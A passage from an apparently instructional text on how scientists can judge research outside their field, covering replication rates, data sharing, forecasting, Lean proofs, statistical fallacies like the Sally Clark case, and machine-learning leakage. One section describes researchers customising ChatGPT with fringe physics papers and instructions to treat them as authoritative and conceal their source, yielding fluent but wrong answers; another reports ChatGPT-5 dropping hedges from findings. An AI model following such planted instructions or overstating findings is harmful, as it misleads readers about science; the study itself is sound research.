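Small samples also produce erratic estimates, and the striking ones are the most likely to get published. One of the preprints reported a correlation of 0.81 in 64 people, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The replication found a correlation of −0.01 in 700 people. Results from large samples can also fail to replicate. Another preprint had 1,152 participants and a p-value below 0.001, but its effect vanished when researchers tried again with 1,339.

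The invented walking study has 60 students. If its p-value is 0.03, the biologist should already expect trouble.

### Data and code

When researchers share their data and analysis code, other people can rerun the analysis and check whether they get the same numbers. Scientists call this reproduction, while replication requires new data. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) gives the published SCORE results. Data were available for only 24% of 600 papers. Analysts tried to reproduce 143 papers and got at least approximately the same result for 74% of them, and exactly the same result for 54%.

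When the original researchers had shared both data and code, the analysts matched 91% of papers approximately and 77% exactly. When the analysts had to rebuild the dataset from public sources such as a census, the figures fell to 38% and 11%. They had to guess at many steps that the papers described too briefly, so the low figures don't mean that most of those researchers had made mistakes, but a reader often has no way to find out whether they had.

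How much the biologist should worry about missing data depends on the field and the year. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) found data for about 54% of papers in political science but only about 3% in education, so an education researcher who shared no data was doing what nearly everyone else in the field did. Some economists had legal or ethical reasons for keeping data private. The SCORE papers date from 2009 to 2018, and journals have tightened their rules since, so missing data is a somewhat worse sign in a recent paper.

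If the data and code are available, the biologist can run the analysis herself, since she knows enough statistics. Miske and colleagues report that for more than half of the papers that came with both, running the code was enough to reproduce the published numbers. But getting the same numbers only shows that the researchers reported their own analysis correctly. In another part of SCORE, at least five analysts reanalysed the data behind each of 100 papers, each using the method they thought best. They reached the original conclusion in 74% of the analyses, found no effect or nothing conclusive in 24%, and found the opposite in 2%.

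### Replications

SCORE's researchers retested 274 claims from 164 papers with new data, usually with much larger samples than the originals. 49% of the papers replicated by the most common standard, which is a statistically significant result in the same direction. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications, which is a drop from about 6% to 1% of the variation in whatever the researchers measured.

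The 49% replication rate depends on the standard used. Tyner and colleagues tried 13 ways of deciding whether a claim had replicated, and the rate ranged from 29% to 75%. The highest rate came from pooling each replication with its original, which counts the original result as evidence for its own replication.

The starting probability also depends on the field. SCORE's rates ran from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, though with only 13 education papers the gap could easily be chance. *Estimating the Replicability of Sports and Exercise Science Research* (2025) describes the first large replication project in its field, in which 28% of studies replicated. An outsider should look for a figure like this before reading a paper from the field, because it gives her a rough estimate of how likely the paper is to replicate if she knows nothing else about it.

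If the biologist finds one replication of the walking study and it failed, she shouldn't conclude that walking does nothing. The new researchers may have been unlucky, made a mistake, or unknowingly changed something that mattered. Van Aert and colleagues calculated how the methods for judging replication perform at the sample sizes typical of SCORE, and found that one original study and one replication often don't contain enough information to settle the matter. They suggest estimating the size of the effect from both studies together instead. In practice, she can take the replication's figure as her best guess.

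A successful replication doesn't make the researchers' explanation true either. Suppose that the students who walked got ten minutes away from their phones, while those who sat still spent the time scrolling. Every team that copied the design would find that the walkers remembered more, but the cause could be the time away from phones rather than the walking. Tyner and colleagues make the same point about faulty measurements, which produce the same misleading result each time.

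### Replies, and what an outsider cannot check

Specialists reply to papers in published comments, in letters to the journal, and most often in brief remarks in later papers that cite the original. The biologist should search for all of these and for any correction or retraction notice. Replies can reveal problems that her own checks can't, because only someone in the field would know to look for them. If specialists disagree in print, she again has to choose between them.

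A scientist who finds no reply to a paper learns little from that. Specialists may have accepted the paper, or they may have thought it not worth answering, as with Weber's late paper on gravitational waves.

Some faults will escape her however careful she is. She can't see an instrument artefact, a signal that comes from the equipment rather than from what the researchers were measuring. In the published paper, the accelerator laboratory's stray carbon would look exactly like old DNA. She also lacks the practical knowledge that people pick up by working in a laboratory and seldom write down. A psychologist might know that students who have just exercised try harder on any test because they have guessed what the experimenter wants. And if she thinks of a flaw in the walking study, she can't tell whether psychologists dealt with it long ago.

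Her checks are therefore better for finding reasons to doubt a paper than for showing that it is sound. SCORE found only weak relationships between whether a paper's numbers could be reproduced, whether its conclusion survived other analyses and whether it replicated, so a paper that passes one check may well fail another.

### How well outsiders predict replication

In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020) tested how well people without subject knowledge can judge research findings. They asked 233 people without a doctorate in psychology to predict which of 27 well-known findings would replicate. Those who read only a short description of each study were right 59% of the time. Those who were also told how strong the original evidence was, in a form such as "moderate evidence", were right 67% of the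 time. This gain of 8 percentage points is about as large as the 9 points by which the first group beat random guessing.

Marcoci and colleagues compared undergraduate beginners with a more experienced group on the COVID-19 claims. The experienced group were mostly doctoral students and early-career researchers, who had published more and knew much more statistics. Each person made a private estimate, saw the estimates and reasons of others in a small group, discussed them, and then estimated again. The beginners' final estimates were on the right side of 50% for 69% of claims, compared with 61% for the experienced group. Average accuracy, which also accounts for confidence, was 0.58 for the beginners and 0.57 for the experienced group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

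Neither result is as good as it looks. Of the 29 claims, 19 replicated, so answering "yes" every time would have been right 66% of the time. The forecasts were also only weakly correlated with the outcomes (0.18 for beginners and 0.25 for the experienced group), and with 29 claims, correlations that small could be due to chance.

Neither group specialised in the subjects of the papers, so this result doesn't show that expertise is useless. The groups differed in general research training, which is roughly what the biologist would bring to psychology, and on this evidence it didn't help. Specialists don't always do well either. Marcoci and colleagues describe a study in which highly published cancer researchers predicted the results of five replications with mice. The researchers were right about statistical significance only 30% of the time, and none of the five studies replicated.

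SCORE collected forecasts on a much larger scale. One team ran prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay out if a claim replicates, so the price serves as a probability. Another used the same kind of group discussion as Marcoci and colleagues. The Center for Open Science reports that, on each team's best measure, the markets were right 76% of the time and the discussion groups 78%. Mody and colleagues give the full range in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers*. The markets were right 68% to 76% of the time, depending on how the researchers turned prices into forecasts, with a median of 73%. The discussion groups ranged from 59% to 78%, with a median of 68%. The teams made forecasts for 3,000 papers but could check them against only 37 replications, so chance could easily move any of these figures by 14 points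 in either direction.

Three other SCORE teams built automated forecasting systems, and none was consistently effective. The programme began in 2019, so this is weak evidence of what current language models could do.

A likelihood ratio measures how much such a forecast should change a probability. Suppose the biologist starts from SCORE's 49%, and a forecaster who is right 76% of the time says that the walking study will replicate. Assuming the forecaster is equally good at spotting successes and failures, the likelihood ratio is 0.76 divided by 0.24, or about 3.2. The forecast raises her probability to 75%. A forecast that the study won't replicate would lower it to 23%. The table repeats the calculation for the other accuracies.

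| Forecaster | How often right | Probability of replication after a "yes" | After a "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople with a description only (Hoogeveen and colleagues) | 59% | 58% | 40% |
| Laypeople told the strength of evidence (Hoogeveen and colleagues) | 67% | 66% | 32% |
| SCORE discussion groups, median (Mody and colleagues) | 68% | 67% | 31% |
| SCORE prediction markets, median (Mody and colleagues) | 73% | 72% | 26% |
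| SCORE prediction markets, best result (Mody and colleagues) | 76% | 75% | 23% |

The starting probability matters as much as the forecaster's accuracy. In sports science, where that probability is 28%, even the forecaster who is right 76% of the time could raise it only to 55%.

The biologist is one person with an hour to spare, so she probably belongs near the 67% row. If the small sample and weak p-value make her doubt the walking study, she should give it about a one in three chance of replicating. Those odds justify letting students take a walk if they like, since there is no downside, but they don't justify rearranging an exam timetable.

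All of these forecasts concern social and behavioural science, where most people have some sense of what is plausible. None of them involved outsiders judging a subject like accelerator physics, and the particle physicist's failure to pick out a specialist in Collins's test is a reason to doubt that outsiders would do as well there.

### Machine-checked proofs

In mathematics, an outsider can now leave part of the checking to a computer. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the basic rules of logic. Mathematicians write such proofs as code in a program like Lean, and a small part of it, the kernel, checks each step. Many proofs build on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems. Until recently, formal proofs of major theorems took years of human labour, but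 in 2026 AI systems began writing them within days.

The most famous case is the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about how the prime numbers are spread out. On 20 November 2026 the number theorist Levent Alpöge, working with the AI model Claude, released a proof. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that there was no paper, only a four-page note and the code. Mathematicians were sure within a day that the proof was correct, though nobody could have read all 17 million lines.

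The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they checked:

- The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, and experts in number theory and in Lean had vetted it.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of Alpöge's code was exactly the statement in Mathlib.
- Several checking programs accepted the proof.

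Lean itself might have a bug that lets a false proof through, as it has had before. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that two independently written kernels accepted the full proof. Programs written by different people in different languages are unlikely to have the same mistake. Two of the checkers also come with a proof that they can't accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is sound.

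A check in Lean, a program that verifies proofs, shows an outsider that a proof is valid, more firmly and quickly than asking number theorists could. It doesn't show that the formal statement means what people say it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives an example in which two lines of code appear to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement in the code is false. A mathematician who knows Lean would notice this at once, but a biologist wouldn't.

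Longer statements are hard to check even for specialists. An AI system has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. Defining the theorem's terms takes about 5,600 lines of code. As of November 2026, the writer of the Xena post had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most complicated of those definitions.

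The code may also prove something other than the paper's headline result. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. For about 38 of those, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. The headline result of one paper is Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never said otherwise, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" next to the title could easily assume that the conjecture itself had been checked.

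So the biologist should ask who checked the statement, and whether anyone besides the people who released the proof has compiled it and compared the two. In the Riemann case, the answers are public. If the proof is about a scientific model, the biologist should also ask what it implies for the real system. In September 2026, OpenAI released a formal proof that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down under certain forces. The proof is about the equations, and physicists still have to work out what it implies for real water.

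### Asking a language model

The biologist could also paste the walking study into a chatbot and ask whether it is any good. Language models are useful for explaining terms, summarising methods and finding related papers, and their training data includes far more psychology than she has read. Whether she should accept a model's assessment depends partly on what that assessment is based on, which she may not be able to see.

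*Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily someone could exploit this. Two physicists on the team went to viXra, an online archive of work that mainstream physics mostly rejects, and chose ten papers on gravitational waves and ten on the fine structure constant, a number of about 1/137 that sets the strength of the electromagnetic force. Their colleagues uploaded the papers to customised versions of ChatGPT 5.1 and told the model to treat them as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work, and not to give references that led back to viXra. They didn't retrain the model. Choosing the papers took about ten hours per topic, and writing the instructions took a few more.

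The physicists then put eleven questions to the customised versions and to ordinary ChatGPT, and two experts marked each answer out of ten. Ordinary ChatGPT scored between 6 and 10. The customised versions scored close to zero, and never more than 2 on gravitational waves. When asked whether a mathematical formula gives the fine structure constant, for example, the customised version gave several, built from numbers such as π and the golden ratio. Physicists regard these matches as coincidence. The answers were fluent and detailed, and the members of the team who weren't physicists could not have told the good answers from the bad without help.

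This demonstration covered two topics and used instructions designed to mislead, and Collins and colleagues say there is no reason to think that anyone will run into such a chatbot today. The ordinary model did well on these questions, where the mainstream view is well established, so the demonstration doesn't show that ordinary models give bad answers about science. It does show that a fluent answer is no evidence of a sound source, since the same model wrote both sets of answers.

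Collins and colleagues also tried ordinary models on harder questions. They asked several to write up a supposed LIGO detection of a neutron star ten times as heavy as the sun spiralling into a black hole of 1,000 solar masses. Neutron stars can't be heavier than about 2.5 suns, but only one or two of the models pointed this out. None pointed out that the signal's frequency would be too low for LIGO to detect. An outsider doesn't know to ask about instrument limits like this. Models have improved a great deal since then, and current ones may well catch both mistakes.

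Better models may not solve the other problem Collins raises, because models learn from text, and the text of a paper like Weber's doesn't show that specialists ignore it. This matters little in well-studied areas, where mainstream writing far outweighs the rest, but more in a small or new field, where a few confidently written papers may be most of the literature.

The biologist can reduce these risks by using a standard model rather than a customised one whose instructions she can't see. She should ask for the best published criticism of the walking study, with references, and read those references, because a paper she has read herself is evidence whatever the model's sources were. It also helps not to reveal which answer she hopes for. If she uploads only the paper and asks whether its conclusion follows, the model may rely mainly on the paper's own account, which doesn't include other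 researchers' objections.

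## How non-specialist readings of technical results go wrong

The biologist may still misread a paper that passes every check in the last section. Outsiders misread technical work in fairly predictable ways. They apply a finding to people it doesn't cover, find an argument more convincing because of technical detail that adds nothing to it, use a formula without its assumptions, or borrow a method without its precautions. They seldom feel confused when they do this, just as the people who said they recognised invented finance terms did not feel ignorant. But each mistake has signs that a reader can learn to spot.

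### Lost scope

Scientists often report findings in sentences like "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". Linguists call such a sentence a generic, meaning a present-tense statement about a whole category with no word like "some" or "most" to limit it. Readers have to work out which patients benefit and how many. A cardiologist can do this because she knows whom such trials usually recruit, but an outsider may assume that the sentence covers everybody.

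Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, tested whether specialists and outsiders read generics differently. They took 18 conclusions from recent papers in psychology and biomedicine and wrote each as a generic, in the past tense, and with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests that". Each of 432 people read one version of every conclusion, without the paper, and rated how credible it was and, on a 5-point scale, how widely it applied, from "only to the people studied" to "all people". The researchers counted anyone with a master's degree or higher as an expert and everyone else as a layperson. They also gave the task to the language models ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, 50 times each.

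The table shows how far each group's ratings of the generics were from those of the 192 laypeople, in points on the 5-point scale.

| Group | Number | How widely the finding applies | How credible it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | 136 | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | 65 | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| Other scientists | 20 | −0.23 (not significant) | −0.12 (not significant) |
| Other experts, such as humanities scholars | 19 | +0.04 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |
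| ChatGPT-5 | 50 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 50 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

Psychologists and biomedical researchers read the conclusions more narrowly than laypeople did. Peters and colleagues conclude that knowledge of the field makes people cautious and that advanced education in general does not. The first claim is plausible, but the evidence for the second is thin. There were only 20 scientists from other fields, so the true difference between them and laypeople could be anything from about −0.5 to just above zero. These scientists may be as cautious as the biomedical researchers or as trusting as laypeople.

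Another result suggests that scientific training partly carries over to other fields. When a conclusion changed from a generic ("reduce") to the past tense ("reduced"), the other scientists lowered their ratings of its scope by 0.42 points more than laypeople did, close to the 0.49 points for psychologists. They seem to have noticed that the past tense is a narrower claim. Laypeople still took past-tense conclusions to apply quite broadly, so scientists can't rely on changing the tense to avoid misleading the public.

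The study had no correct answers to score people against, and some of these findings may well hold for nearly everyone, so a narrow reading isn't always better. Specialists also cause part of the problem, since even those who read generics cautiously may write them carelessly. Peters and colleagues cite surveys of published papers in which scientists often wrote generics after studying small, unrepresentative samples.

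Chatbots can make the problem worse. The researchers asked people and chatbots how to word a statistically significant finding of medium size. Among the people who chose a wording, 64% preferred "this study suggests" and 6% preferred an unqualified generic statement. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic statement in 52% of its runs, and in one run it explained that hedging can make a message harder for non-experts to interpret. A chatbot may therefore drop a finding's qualifications, and someone who reads only its summary may then interpret what is left too broadly. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested and may do better.

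A reader can catch an overgeneralized claim by looking for a present-tense sentence about a whole category, such as "people", "patients" or "mice", and replacing the category with the group that was studied.

### Borrowed prestige

Kimmo Eriksson moved from pure mathematics to social science and came to suspect that his new colleagues were too impressed by equations. In *The nonsense math effect* (2012), he tested this on 200 Americans with postgraduate degrees who had experience reading research reports. Each read the abstracts of two real papers, one on how a fishing and foraging community shares food and one on how a criminal record affects job applications, and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100.

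Eriksson chose one of the two abstracts at random and added a sentence presenting a mathematical model of "sequential effects", with an equation he had adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything the symbols could stand for. The table shows how many more points people gave an abstract when it included the equation.

| Field of the reader's degree | Number of readers | Average gain from the equation |
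|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

The gain was small compared with the differences between individual readers, whose results typically varied by about 20 points. It was at least as large among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100, so this experience didn't protect them. Eriksson suspects that people who lack mathematical skill can't evaluate an equation and so give it the benefit of the doubt, but he didn't test that explanation. People with science degrees may differ from the others in some other way. The figure for medicine is based on 16 readers, so we can conclude very little from it.

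The biologist would probably have ignored the equation, but she might have trusted an explanation more because it mentioned the brain. In 2008 the psychologist Deena Weisberg and her colleagues gave people descriptions of psychological findings, each with an explanation. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. A good explanation said that people have trouble switching to another person's point of view. A bad one only repeated the finding, by saying that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Some versions also attributed the effect to frontal lobe circuitry known to be involved in self-knowledge, which added nothing to the explanation.

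Adding irrelevant neuroscience to bad explanations raised their ratings among 81 novices and 22 students taking a course in cognitive neuroscience, but not among 48 neuroscience experts, according to the summary in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024). The experts liked good explanations less when irrelevant neuroscience was added. The students' result is a warning to scientists who have learned a little about a neighbouring field, though the sample was small.

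Later work mostly supports the effect but suggests it is smaller. A meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin of 60 experiments with about 13,800 people found a mild effect among laypeople. In a new online study of 430 people by Väth and colleagues, the neuroscience again raised ratings mostly among those with less expertise. People at every level of expertise preferred good explanations to bad ones, but by a surprisingly small margin.

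A classroom version gave a different result. From 2008 to 2022, 887 biology and biochemistry undergraduates at the University of Göttingen each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge, either good or bad and with or without neuroscience, on a scale from −2 to 2. The good explanation scored 0.83 without the neuroscience and 0.28 with it. The bad one scored about zero either way. Perhaps biology students are harder to impress, but the study used a single item, and its results varied a lot from year to year.

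The evidence is weaker for a related claim, that pictures of brains are especially persuasive. *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"*, a review, found little support for it. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* lists several studies in which text alone produced the effect, and cites one in which adding images made no further difference. Many scientists probably still believe the claim about pictures, because it is a memorable finding from outside their field.

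The biologist can check for borrowed prestige by deleting the technical sentence and seeing whether the explanation loses anything. Without the frontal lobe, the good explanation above still gives the reason for the effect, while the bad one only repeats the finding in other words. For an equation, she can check whether the paper defines the symbols and uses the equation to derive something. This test can mislead her when a sentence matters for a reason she can't see, so she should ask a specialist about any sentence that fails.

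### Dropped assumptions

In 1999 an English jury convicted Sally Clark, a solicitor, of murdering her two baby sons, who had died about a year apart at around eleven and eight weeks old. Most of the evidence was medical, and the doctors disagreed about it. The best-known evidence was a statistic from Sir Roy Meadow, a professor of paediatrics, who told the jury how rarely two babies in a family like the Clarks would die of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), the term for infant deaths that remain unexplained after a full investigation.

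He took his starting figure from a large study of infant deaths. Its researchers had picked out three risk factors: a smoker in the home, no wage earner, and a mother under 27 who already had a child. They estimated that 1 baby in 8,543 died of SIDS in families with none of these, and the Clarks had none. Meadow then multiplied:

> 1/8,543 × 1/8,543 = 1/72,982,849, or about 1 in 73 million

The probability that two events both happen is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given that the first has happened. Squaring the figure is therefore correct only if a first SIDS death leaves the next baby's risk unchanged. The Royal Statistical Society (2001) objected that nobody at the trial had given evidence for this, and that unknown genetic or environmental factors might well predispose some families to SIDS.

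Researchers disagree about how much a first death raises the risk of a second. The philosopher Neven Sesardic (2007) reviews the studies in *Sudden Infant Death or Murder?* and thinks a factor above 4 is very unlikely, though one study put it at 6. A submission to the Folbigg Inquiry, an Australian inquiry into another mother's convictions, cites an estimate of 5 to 10 by the mathematician Ray Hill. The table shows how these factors change Meadow's figure.

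| How many times likelier a SIDS death is after an earlier one | Probability of two SIDS deaths |
|---|---|
| 1 (Meadow's assumption) | 1 in 73 million |
| 4 | 1 in 18 million |
| 6 | 1 in 12 million |
| 10 | 1 in 7 million |

The 1 in 8,543 was also less certain than it looked. In *Sally Clark Appeal*, his written statement for the defence, the statistician Philip Dawid roughly reconstructed how the study might have reached it, and guessed that as few as four of the SIDS babies in the analysis came from families with no risk factors. If so, the true rate could easily be three times as high, and squaring that rate would give about 1 in 9 million.

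According to The Independent's *Child abuse expert 'used statistics out of context' at cot death trial*, a disciplinary panel of the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, later heard that Meadow's figure of 1 in 73 million came from the study's own report. The study's chief author told the panel that the figure was never meant as a real estimate. The report warned that its figures took no account of other factors that might run in families, but the jury saw only the table, and Meadow didn't mention the warning. He compared the two deaths to backing an 80-to-1 outsider in the Grand National, Britain's most famous horse race, and winning four years running. This comparison assumes that the deaths were independent, because he described a different horse each year, and two horses have much less in common than two brothers.

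At Sally Clark's trial, Roy Meadow told the jury that the chance of two cot deaths in a family like hers was 1 in 73 million. He added that, with about 700,000 births a year in Britain, this would happen by chance about once in a hundred years. The Royal Statistical Society's *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002) points out that the 1 in 73 million applied only to families with none of three risk factors, while the 700,000 births included every kind of family.

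When someone multiplies probabilities, a reader should ask what shows that the events are independent. It also helps to ask whether specialists act as if the result were true. Judges who reconsidered the case in 2003 noted that the health service had a programme to support and monitor families after a cot death. If a second death were a 1 in 73 million event, that programme would have been almost pointless.

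### The wrong probability

Even if the figure of 1 in 73 million had been right, it would have been the probability that a family like the Clarks would lose two babies to SIDS. Some newspapers reported it as the probability that the Clark babies had died naturally. Lawyers and statisticians call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy. It confuses the probability of the evidence if a defendant is innocent with the probability that the defendant is innocent given the evidence.

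Dawid showed the error by applying the same reasoning to murder. Of the 649,489 babies born in England and Wales in 1996, the authorities later classified 14 as murdered in their first year. That is about 1 in 46,000, and squaring it gives about 1 in 2 billion for two murders in one family. By the logic that convicted Clark, nobody could have murdered her babies either. Dawid added that the same logic would prove they were still alive, because two babies in one family are so unlikely to die of any cause.

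Two babies had died, so the jury needed to know which of the unlikely explanations was less unlikely. Dawid (2008), in *Statistics and the Law*, makes the comparison with the two figures above:

> odds of murder against SIDS = (1 in 2 billion) ÷ (1 in 73 million) = 0.0365

Those odds correspond to a 3.5% probability of murder. Dawid calls both figures highly suspect and uses them only to show the method. The next step is to multiply the odds by how many times more likely the doctors' findings are after a murder than after SIDS. If that ratio were five, a value Dawid uses purely as an illustration, the probability would rise from 3.5% to about 15%. The jury heard nothing about the murder rate, and nobody at the trial was qualified in statistics.

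The comparison also assumes that SIDS and murder were the only possibilities, but laboratory results suggested that the younger boy might have died of a bacterial infection. The Court of Appeal rejected Clark's first appeal in 2000. It accepted that the 1 in 73 million figure was a distraction but thought the rest of the case was overwhelming. Her second appeal succeeded in January 2003, mainly because the pathologist had not disclosed the laboratory results. In their judgment, available from the National Archives, the judges also said that the statistics would probably have been a separate reason to allow the appeal. They suspected that the comparison with the Grand National had a major effect on the jury.

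A reader who sees a very small probability should ask what it is the probability of, and how probable the same evidence is under the other explanations.

### When the statisticians left their field

Sesardic argues that the statisticians did what they accused Meadow of doing. Whether SIDS deaths are independent is a question about babies, which statistics alone can't answer. Meadow had written in 1997 that there was no reason to expect SIDS to recur in a family, and in 2001 the American Academy of Pediatrics considered an increased risk unlikely. The Royal Statistical Society had relied on what it called strong reasons, in advance of any data, to doubt independence. Sesardic replies that there are such reasons on the other side too, since parents who have lost a baby will probably take extra care of the next one.

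Sesardic also criticises the murder figures. In a 2002 paper, Dawid counted seven infant homicides in England and Wales for 1997. He left out 17 deaths that officials had not yet classified, although most such cases turn out to be homicides, and the police recorded 33 infant homicides that year. Some deaths recorded as SIDS are also undetected killings. If 10% are, Sesardic calculates that a single SIDS death is about 5.6 times as likely as a homicide, compared with about 70 times using Dawid's figure. A baby whose parent has already killed a sibling and escaped detection is in much more danger than other babies, so squaring the murder rate to estimate the chance of two murders is also a mistake.

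Sesardic makes a good case that the Society was too sure that SIDS deaths are not independent. But most of the studies he cites that measured the risk did find some increase, so the Society was probably right about the direction of the error. His corrections also don't undermine Dawid's main point, because he too compares SIDS and murder as explanations. The most direct evidence comes from a British follow-up of families who had already lost a baby unexpectedly, described in Newswise's *Repeated unexpected infant deaths most likely to be from natural causes*. It found 18 families with two SIDS deaths and two with probable double homicides, which would make murder 10% likely before anyone looked at the details of a case. Sesardic thinks the study counted some suspicious deaths as SIDS, which would make the true figure higher, but it would have to be far higher to justify the impression that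 the jury received.

Clark's defenders made mistakes too. Stephen Watkins, an epidemiologist, argued in the *British Medical Journal* in 2000 that the court should disregard the first death because it had drawn attention to Clark. Dawid replies that the second death, not the first, aroused suspicion, and that on Watkins's principle no court could convict anyone on the evidence that led to the arrest.

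### Gödel's theorem without its conditions

People also drop the conditions of mathematical theorems. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any formal system is incomplete if it is consistent, has rules that a machine could check, and can express a certain amount of whole-number arithmetic. Incomplete means that some statements in the system's language can be neither proved nor disproved within it. A reader who overlooks the three conditions may think Gödel proved that no body of thought can ever be complete.

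In *Gödel's Theorem: An Incomplete Guide to Its Use and Abuse* (2005), the logician Torkel Franzén collected misuses of the theorem, including arguments that apply it to the Bible. The Bible has no formal rules of proof, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The theorem's conditions also exclude some mathematics. Alfred Tarski proved that the elementary theory of the real numbers, with addition and multiplication, is complete. Gödel's theorem doesn't apply there because the theory can't define which real numbers are whole numbers.

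Scientists can make a subtler version of this mistake. In 2004 the physicist Freeman Dyson argued that physics must be inexhaustible, because its laws include the rules of mathematics and so fall under Gödel's theorem. The logician Solomon Feferman answered that a formal theory of physics would leave some statements of arithmetic undecided, but that its specifically physical laws could still be complete.

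A reader who meets a famous theorem outside mathematics should look up its conditions and check whether each one holds for the thing the theorem is supposed to apply to. In Franzén's example, someone who had never studied logic could do this in a few minutes.

### Borrowed methods

Researchers in many sciences now use machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from examples. They normally train the program on some of their data and test it on the rest to see how well it would do on new cases. Leakage happens when the training includes information that the program would not have in real use. The program then does better in the test than it will in practice.

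Suppose the biologist wants a program that detects a disease from photographs of tissue, and she has ten photographs from each of 100 patients. She picks 800 of the 1,000 at random to train the program and tests it on the rest. Almost every patient in the test set will also be in the training set, so the program can score well by learning to recognise each patient's tissue, and it may be useless for a new patient. She has treated ten photographs of one person as independent, much the same mistake as treating two brothers' deaths as independent. She should have put all of each patient's photographs in either the training set or the test set.

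Leakage can also occur when a researcher fills in missing values using the whole dataset before splitting it, or trains on later years and tests on earlier ones. A program that predicts high blood pressure may use a list of each patient's drugs, including those for high blood pressure.

In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan gathered published reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. They also reanalysed research on predicting civil wars, where several prominent papers had reported that complex machine-learning models far outperformed logistic regression, a much older statistical method. The advantage came from leakage; in one paper, the researchers had filled in missing values in the training and test data together. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex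 models did not perform meaningfully better than logistic regression.

By 2024 a running list of machine-learning papers with data leakage had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields, and it will keep growing as more people check. It includes only published errors, so it can't show what share of all machine-learning papers have leakage. It does show that the error can survive peer review. Political scientists who review a paper on civil war, for example, may know a lot about the wars but little about how to split a dataset.

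An outsider can look for a few signs:

- The program is far more accurate than older methods on a problem that specialists consider hard.
- The authors prepared the data before they set the test cases aside.
- The same person, place or event could appear in both the training and the test data.
- Somebody using the program for real would not yet know one of the facts it relies on.

If the paper doesn't describe how the authors split the data, the biologist can look in their code, when they have shared it.

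### Specialists make these errors too

Researchers also misread the statistics they use every week. Many people read a p-value of 0.01 as a 1% chance that there is no effect. This is the prosecutor's fallacy again, because a p-value is calculated by assuming that there is no effect.

Readers who take a 0.05 significance threshold to mean that 5% of significant results are wrong can greatly underestimate how many are. In an invented example, psychologists test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are right. Their studies detect 80 of the 100 real effects, but 5% of the 900 wrong ideas, or 45, also pass the threshold by luck. Of the 125 significant results, 45 are therefore wrong, which is 36%, or about seven times the reader's estimate.

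In 2002 the psychologists Heiko Haller and Stefan Krauss showed people at German universities a result with a p-value of 0.01 and six statements about what it meant, all of them false. All 44 psychology students accepted at least one, as did about 90% of the 39 research psychologists and 80% of the 30 people who taught statistics to psychologists.

In *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals* (2014), Rink Hoekstra and colleagues tested how well psychology researchers and students understand confidence intervals. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies. It doesn't follow that any particular interval has a 95% chance of containing that value. The team showed 120 researchers and 442 students six false statements about one interval. Both groups accepted more than three on average, and the researchers hardly did better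 than the students, who had not yet studied the subject. Researchers who reported more experience with statistics did no better than the others.

Some of those statements are close to true on a looser reading of "probability", so the average may overstate the confusion, and a false belief about what a p-value means needn't ruin an experiment. But expertise in memory or emotion doesn't make psychologists specialists in statistics, even though they use it constantly. The biologist can rely on a psychologist to know whether students in the walking study guess what the experimenter wants, but if he tells her that a p-value of 0.03 means the finding is 97% certain, she should ask a statistician.

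## Judging an outsider's claim about your own field

A physicist at an accelerator laboratory gets an email from a biologist he has never met, who thinks his background correction is wrong. Checking her argument would take an afternoon. He also has an email from a retired engineer who thinks carbon-14 decays faster in summer, and he can't spend an afternoon on everyone who writes.

A scientist judging an outsider's claim needs a prior probability, which should come from how often similar claims turn out to be right. Nobody seems to have counted that for unsolicited emails, but researchers have studied related questions, including how well scientists do when they publish outside their usual area and who wins when a company asks strangers for help with a problem.

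### How well newcomers do on average

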